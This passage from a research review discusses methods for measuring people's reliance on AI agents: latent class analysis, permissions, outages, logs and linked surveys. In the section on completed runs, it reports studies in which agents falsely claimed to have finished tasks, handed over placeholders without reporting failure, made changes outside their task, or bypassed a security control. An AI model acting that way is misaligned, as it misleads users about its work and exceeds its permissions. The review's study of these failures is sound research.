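A better way to choose weights is to compare the indicators with a separately measured outcome. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) scored participants' overreliance on each of three tasks, then looked for sequences of logged actions typical of high and low scorers. A researcher could do the same with agents by counting the planted errors each participant misses, fitting the weights on half of the participants and testing them on the other half.

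In *Beyond AI Literacy*, Verí (2026) pooled three studies that compared people's ratings of their own skill with their scores on tests of AI knowledge. The correlation was 0.055, with a confidence interval from about −0.05 to 0.16. This evidence is limited because all three studies came from one research programme and tested knowledge rather than reliance. Still, it gives no reason to score people on self-ratings instead of performance, even though self-ratings are easy to collect. Verí also found no validated test for individuals that covers the whole job of supervising an agent, from setting its permissions to recovering from its mistakes and reviewing its work independently.

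### Latent class analysis

Latent class analysis looks for hidden groups in the data, so the researcher doesn't have to choose cut-offs or weights. The method assumes, as *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) explains, that each person belongs to exactly one unobserved group and that membership accounts for the associations between observed variables. If people who let an agent pay also tend to use it every month, the model attributes this to a group of people who do both. Within a group, knowing that someone does one of these things should not help predict whether she does the other.

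Suppose the model finds two groups, which the researcher names "triers" and "delegators":

| Behaviour | Triers (80% of people) | Delegators (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Used the agent in each of the past three months | 10% | 90% |
| Let it make a payment | 5% | 80% |
| Left its work unchanged | 40% | 80% |

To classify someone, the model multiplies the size of each group by the chance that a member would behave as she did. For a person who did all three things, this gives

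0.8 × 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.40 = 0.0016 for triers, and

0.2 × 0.90 × 0.80 × 0.80 = 0.1152 for delegators.

The probability that she is a delegator is 0.1152 ÷ (0.1152 + 0.0016), or about 99%. For someone who used the agent every month and left its work unchanged but never let it pay, the probability is 49%. Counting that person as a trier would hide this uncertainty. In practice, the model also has to estimate the group sizes and all the percentages from the data.

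Researchers usually try different numbers of groups and keep the number that fits best after a penalty for complexity. They can't tell from the fit what the groups mean. *Normative boundaries of AI in scientific work* (2026) found four groups among PhD researchers. Members of the largest were fairly comfortable using AI to track and summarise literature but much less comfortable using it to design experiments or write. Another 34% were uncomfortable with AI in research generally, and 16% were comfortable with it for almost everything. The remaining group could have consisted of people who were unsure, had little experience with AI, or did not use it.

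With agents, the groups might reflect differences in the product more than differences between users. If a company changes its default settings, the model could produce a group of "confident delegators" who simply signed up after the change.

Latent class analysis can also miss rare groups. If 1% of users resemble the shop owner, a sample of 1,000 has only about ten of them, and the best-fitting model may well merge them with other occasional users. A fixed rule is therefore probably the better starting point for consequential delegation, and researchers can use latent class analysis to explore what the rule leaves out. To validate the groups, they can check whether the same groups appear in a new sample, whether people stay in the same group a few months later, and whether membership predicts something the model did not use, such as failing to notice a planted error.

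### Standing permissions and costly mistakes

Some behaviour, such as giving an agent standing permission to spend money or send messages, is hard to explain as mere curiosity. To use this as a test, researchers need to know the date and limits of the permission, who set it, and what the agent did under it. Without a list of the agent's actions, they would count people who granted access and then forgot about it as relying on the agent.

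The best evidence on this comes from an earlier kind of automation. Ge, Zheng and colleagues (2021), in *Human–Robot Interaction*, studied a Chinese website where people lend money to strangers. In April 2015 it introduced a free robo-advisor, a program that chose loans and invested in them. Lenders set an amount and a level of risk, and could switch the program off at any time. In 18 months of records from 4,374 lenders, 63% used the robo-advisor for at least one loan. A year after its launch, the program was making more than half of all bids on the site.

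These lenders risked their own money and did not have to choose each loan, so the records are much stronger evidence of reliance than a count of accounts. But the robo-advisor had a far narrower task than today's agents, and investors expect some loans to fail.

Returning to an agent after a costly error is a demanding test of reliance, because the person has now experienced a mistake. In the same records, lenders gave the robo-advisor a slightly smaller share of their bids when more of its loans had defaulted in the previous month. In Ge and colleagues' model, a doubling of defaults went with a fall of about one percentage point in that share. (They describe it as a 1.4% fall for each 1% rise in defaults, but their equation implies a much smaller effect.) Defaults two months earlier made no clear difference, and the program's rate of return did not seem to matter either. Most lenders evidently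 kept relying on it through ordinary losses.

Lenders who changed the robo-advisor's share more had lower returns, so cutting it back was not necessarily wise, and leaving it alone may have been appropriate reliance. But these lenders may also have differed in other ways that affected their returns.

People can also return because they value the AI for other reasons. In *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026), one interviewee described a chatbot that said it would prepare a presentation and failed ten hours before her meeting. She made the presentation herself and kept using the chatbot, which she credited with much larger benefits in her life. Her return shows that she is attached to the chatbot, but she may never again rely on it for a presentation. Researchers therefore have to check whether people give the AI the same task again with as much at stake,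 and whether they now keep a backup.

They also have to know whether the person noticed the error. Someone who never discovers that an agent paid the wrong supplier will keep using it, and her record will look like that of someone who noticed the error and kept using the agent anyway.

### Working without a second check

The shop owner passes another test of consequential delegation because she doesn't check the agent's work in parallel. To apply this test, researchers need to know about checks outside the agent's own program, such as a second spreadsheet or a call to a supplier. Chiatti and colleagues proposed traces of checking and recovery that would provide some of this information, but nobody has collected them yet.

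Public code reviews are the closest thing to a record of how people check work in ordinary use. Salerno and colleagues cite a study in which proposed changes written with AI help received fewer comments and reviews than changes by humans alone, and projects accepted them faster. This could mean that reviewers relied on the AI, that the changes were simpler, or that reviewers ran the code and had no comments to make. They also cite an eye-tracking study in which developers looked longer at code labelled as AI-written but did not review it more thoroughly overall, although they said they intended to.

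Evidence that a company's checks were missing or failed often appears only once the damage is public. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (2026) cites an A$440,000 Deloitte report whose fabricated research and quotations were discovered only after publication. Any checks before publication had therefore failed. But researchers can't estimate a rate from scandals, because scandals leave out the unchecked reports that turned out to be correct.

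### When the AI is unavailable

If people depend on an AI, something should change when they lose it. The diner would not notice an outage. The analyst would carry on, because she already does all the work herself. If the outage fell on payday, the shop owner would have to pay 40 invoices by hand, wait, or pay late, and her choice would show how much she depended on the agent. An outage on most other days of the month would not affect her.

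Researchers need the exact times of outages and an hourly or minute-by-minute measure of activity, and financial markets provide both. *Accounting for AI in the stock market* (Lee) describes a study in which trading volume on the New York Stock Exchange was about 6% below average during eight major ChatGPT outages in 2023. *GenAI-Induced Retail Herding* (He, 2026) found that trading by private investors fell by 5.6% in five-minute intervals when ChatGPT was fully down.

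This is good evidence that some investors used ChatGPT when deciding whether to trade. It does not give the share who relied on it, because

fall in trading = share of trading that uses the AI × share of that trading that stops without it.

A fall of 6% could mean that 6% of trading used ChatGPT and all of it stopped, or that 30% used it and one fifth of that stopped. Investors can also switch to a rival during an outage, as a researcher on the stock exchange study points out, so the effect of one product's outage can understate reliance on AI in general. Neither study shows that ChatGPT placed any trades.

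*AIDA* (2026) comes closer to measuring automated action. It combines a list of 709 disruptions at 17 AI companies with records from Ethereum, a public blockchain where some traders use small programs to profit from price differences. In hours when OpenAI's services were down, traders released about a third fewer new programs than usual. Programs already in use kept trading at nearly their normal rate during outages at any of the companies. Traders probably relied on AI to write and release the programs, which could then run without it. New releases recovered by the third day after a disruption, so traders seem to have postponed the work.

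A firm that used AI to build its payment system could look independent of AI during an outage if the finished system doesn't call a model. A firm that has an agent choose which invoices to pay would stop paying them. The outage test distinguishes these cases if researchers measure the use of AI to build systems separately from its use to run them.

Longer interruptions can show whether people have other ways of working. *Beyond Code* (2025) discusses a study of Italy's temporary ban on ChatGPT in 2023, which found that developers there produced about as much code, of about the same quality. The ban was brief, and some developers may have found ways around it. The result is also of little use for judging reliance now, because ChatGPT could not work through a software task on its own then.

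Researchers can also ask people to stop using AI temporarily. In *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026), knowledge workers kept diaries during four days without language models, then gave interviews about the gaps that appeared in their work. Diaries can show why an outage matters, which trading volumes can't. But people who volunteer to go without AI for four days may depend on it less than those who refuse, and they can put off their most urgent tasks.

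Random assignment removes some of these problems. In experiments with 1,222 people, *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026) gave some participants AI help with arithmetic or reading comprehension and then took it away. These participants then did worse and gave up more often than people who had never had the help, so using AI can make people less able to manage without it, at least for a while. A person who struggles during an outage may have lost practice since she started delegating, so her difficulties don't show that she needed the agent when she began.

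### After the agent reports that it has finished

Provider logs contain many completed runs, each a piece of delegated work from the user's instruction to the agent's final report. Two studies of users' own accounts show why it is unsafe to assume that somebody relied on the work from every run.

*Value-Sensitive Delegation in Everyday AI Agent Use* (Ma, Yang and colleagues, 2026) draws on 1.1 million Reddit posts and comments from late January to late April 2026 about OpenClaw, an open-source agent that runs on the user's own computer and takes instructions through chat apps. A language model picked out first-person accounts and labelled what the writer valued, which part of the agent was involved, and whether the writer got what they valued. This left 73,093 posts, of which 44,767 also described an outcome.

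Writers got what they valued in 68% of the posts about whether the agent did the task well, but in only 29% of those about the work of supervising it. In all six groups of values that Ma and colleagues distinguished, most posts about supervision were negative. The posts are better evidence of what supervision involves than of how common it is or how many users find it a burden, because only 1,914 of them, about 4% of those with an outcome, were mainly about supervision, and people rarely write about watching an agent unless it annoys them.

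Some writers found that an agent had stopped without acting, or had handed over something that only looked finished. One complained that free models sometimes delivered a placeholder without reporting a failure. These users could no longer tell whether the agent had done the work just because a run had ended, so they went back to checking it themselves. Others kept one fixed check, such as a rule that the agent could not send anything without a human involved.

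People seldom gave up the agent after repeated failures. Instead, they changed the model, moved the agent to another computer or gave it easier tasks. A retention figure would count them as loyal users even though they now trusted the agent with less. Measures of activity can also mislead. One user discovered that the agent was running 48 times a day just to check for scheduled tasks, so most of its activity involved no delegated task.

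Mittal and colleagues looked for delegation failures, in which an agent handles a task in a way the user did not expect. Using a classifier, they found 6,623 separate failures described in 4,367 of 163,487 Reddit posts from January 2025 to June 2026. In about 10% of the failures, the agent claimed to have done something it had not done. In another 4.5%, it stopped before the task was complete. A log based on the agent's own reports could record many of these as successes.

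The researchers then recruited 73 people who used agents often and asked them to describe a failure. Only 36 recalled a specific one, and their answers covered 14 of the 23 kinds of failure studied. After reading short scenarios, participants reported experiencing all 23 kinds between them. A survey that only asks whether an agent has ever let someone down will therefore miss many failures, though scenarios may also lead people to remember failures that did not happen as described.

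Participants expected the most serious kinds of failure to be the hardest to notice. For example, flattery is visible in the conversation, but an agent that bypasses a security control may leave no sign there. If the participants are right, the repairs that researchers can observe will mostly follow less serious mistakes.

One participant discarded all of an agent's changes after finding that it had made changes outside its task, then redid the fix by hand. This person called the failure only slightly serious and was somewhat likely to delegate again. A usage log could record a completed run followed by more use, even though nothing in the final program depended on the agent's work.

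People who had experienced a failure were also more willing to delegate afterwards than people who had only imagined one, by almost 0.9 points on a five-point scale. Experience may have taught them how to repair the damage. But all the participants were current users, so the comparison left out anyone who had quit after a bad failure.

Tracking what happens to an agent's work would give better evidence than counting its runs. For code, researchers can measure how much of the agent's contribution remains after a month. For payments, they can look for refunds and reversals. Work that survives has at least been used, though it may have survived because someone checked it carefully or because nobody checked it.

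### Linking answers to logs

Researchers can use logs to see what an agent did and how often, and survey the agent's user to learn why she delegated the task and whether she checked the result elsewhere. If she agrees, they can link her survey answers to her records.

*Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) describes an optional 11-question survey that OpenAI showed in ChatGPT's web interface. The researchers linked the answers to internal account identifiers and used automated analysis to compare them with respondents' use of ChatGPT, while protecting the privacy of their conversations. A similar pop-up could appear a day after an agent makes a payment and ask whether the user had opened the invoice. Users would have less time to forget than in an ordinary survey.

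People can also donate their records, as they did in Cheng and colleagues' study of chatbot histories. After seeing the analysis of their use, many participants were dissatisfied and said they intended to ask AI for fewer decisions. Showing people their results is a fair return for their data, but it may change the behaviour that a follow-up study is meant to measure.

Researchers can sometimes link two sets of records without a survey. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, the study of GitHub developers by Demirer, Musolff and Yang, linked data on the developers' AI use to their public activity, so it could compare the extra code with the number of projects and releases. This method shows what happened to the work but not whether anyone read it.

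Consent creates a selection problem, because careful people may be more willing to show their records. Suppose 200 of an agent's 1,000 users let it pay without checking. If 5% of them agree to take part, compared with 15% of the others, the linked sample has 130 people, of whom 10 let the agent pay without checking. That is 8% of the sample, compared with 20% of all users. The provider can detect part of this bias by comparing the overall number and size of payments for people who agreed and people who did not, but it can't detect differences in checking that happens outside the product.

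An agent's records also contain other people's information. The shop owner can consent for herself, but her suppliers have not agreed to share their bank details. Software on her computer could sort the payments into categories and send researchers only the totals, but this would make sorting mistakes harder to find.

In companies, an employee may have no right to share the records, and may worry that a manager will learn how many requests she approved without reading. *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* acknowledges that participants' answers may have been affected because the company commissioned the study and the interviewer worked there. An outside researcher who reports only on large groups of employees would be more likely to get honest answers.

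### Which method supports which claim

The table shows which claims each method can support when researchers apply it well. If a survey's questions mention "agents" without describing an action, for example, the answers would not fully support even the claim that someone has tried an agent. "Partly" means that the method partly supports the claim.

| Method | Has tried | Uses regularly | Lets it act | Lets it act where it matters | Does not check | Consumers and enterprises |
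|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey about past actions | Supported | Supported | Partly | Partly | Partly | Consumers know their own habits; a firm's respondent may not know what its agents do |
| Survey about willingness | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Consumers imagine a product; executives may describe plans |
| Experiment with planted errors | Unsupported | Unsupported | Partly | Partly | Supported | Stakes for consumers are usually small; firms can test staff during real work |
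| Provider's usage logs | Supported | Supported | Supported | Partly | Unsupported | A consumer account usually has one user; a firm's may serve many |
| Approval records | Supported | Supported | Supported | Partly | Partly | Consumers may keep a default; an administrator may choose for employees |
| Stakes ratings of sampled actions | Unsupported | Unsupported | Supported | Partly | Unsupported | A firm's later reviews are often invisible to the provider |
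| Public files and tool downloads | Partly | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Unsupported | Few consumers publish files; firms keep their most sensitive ones private |
| Agents' changes to public code | Supported | Supported | Supported | Partly | Unsupported | Covers programmers; most company code is private |
| Marked payments | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Partly | Card records suit consumer purchases; firms also pay by bank transfer |
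| Outage or withdrawal | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Unsupported | Consumers can often wait; firms may have a backup |
| Survey linked to logs | Supported | Supported | Supported | Supported | Partly | Consumers can consent for themselves; employees may need the firm's permission |

Only a test with planted errors can fully support the claim that people don't check an agent's work, and the result applies only to the people and tasks tested. Firms can run such tests with false invoices. Testing consumers is harder, because a provider that added unwanted goods to real shopping baskets would soon lose its customers. The provider could instead recruit people who agree to occasional test orders. It would promise to cancel these orders before any money moves, and record how many the participants notice. Because participants would know to expect tests, they would probably miss a smaller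 share of the orders than they would in ordinary use.
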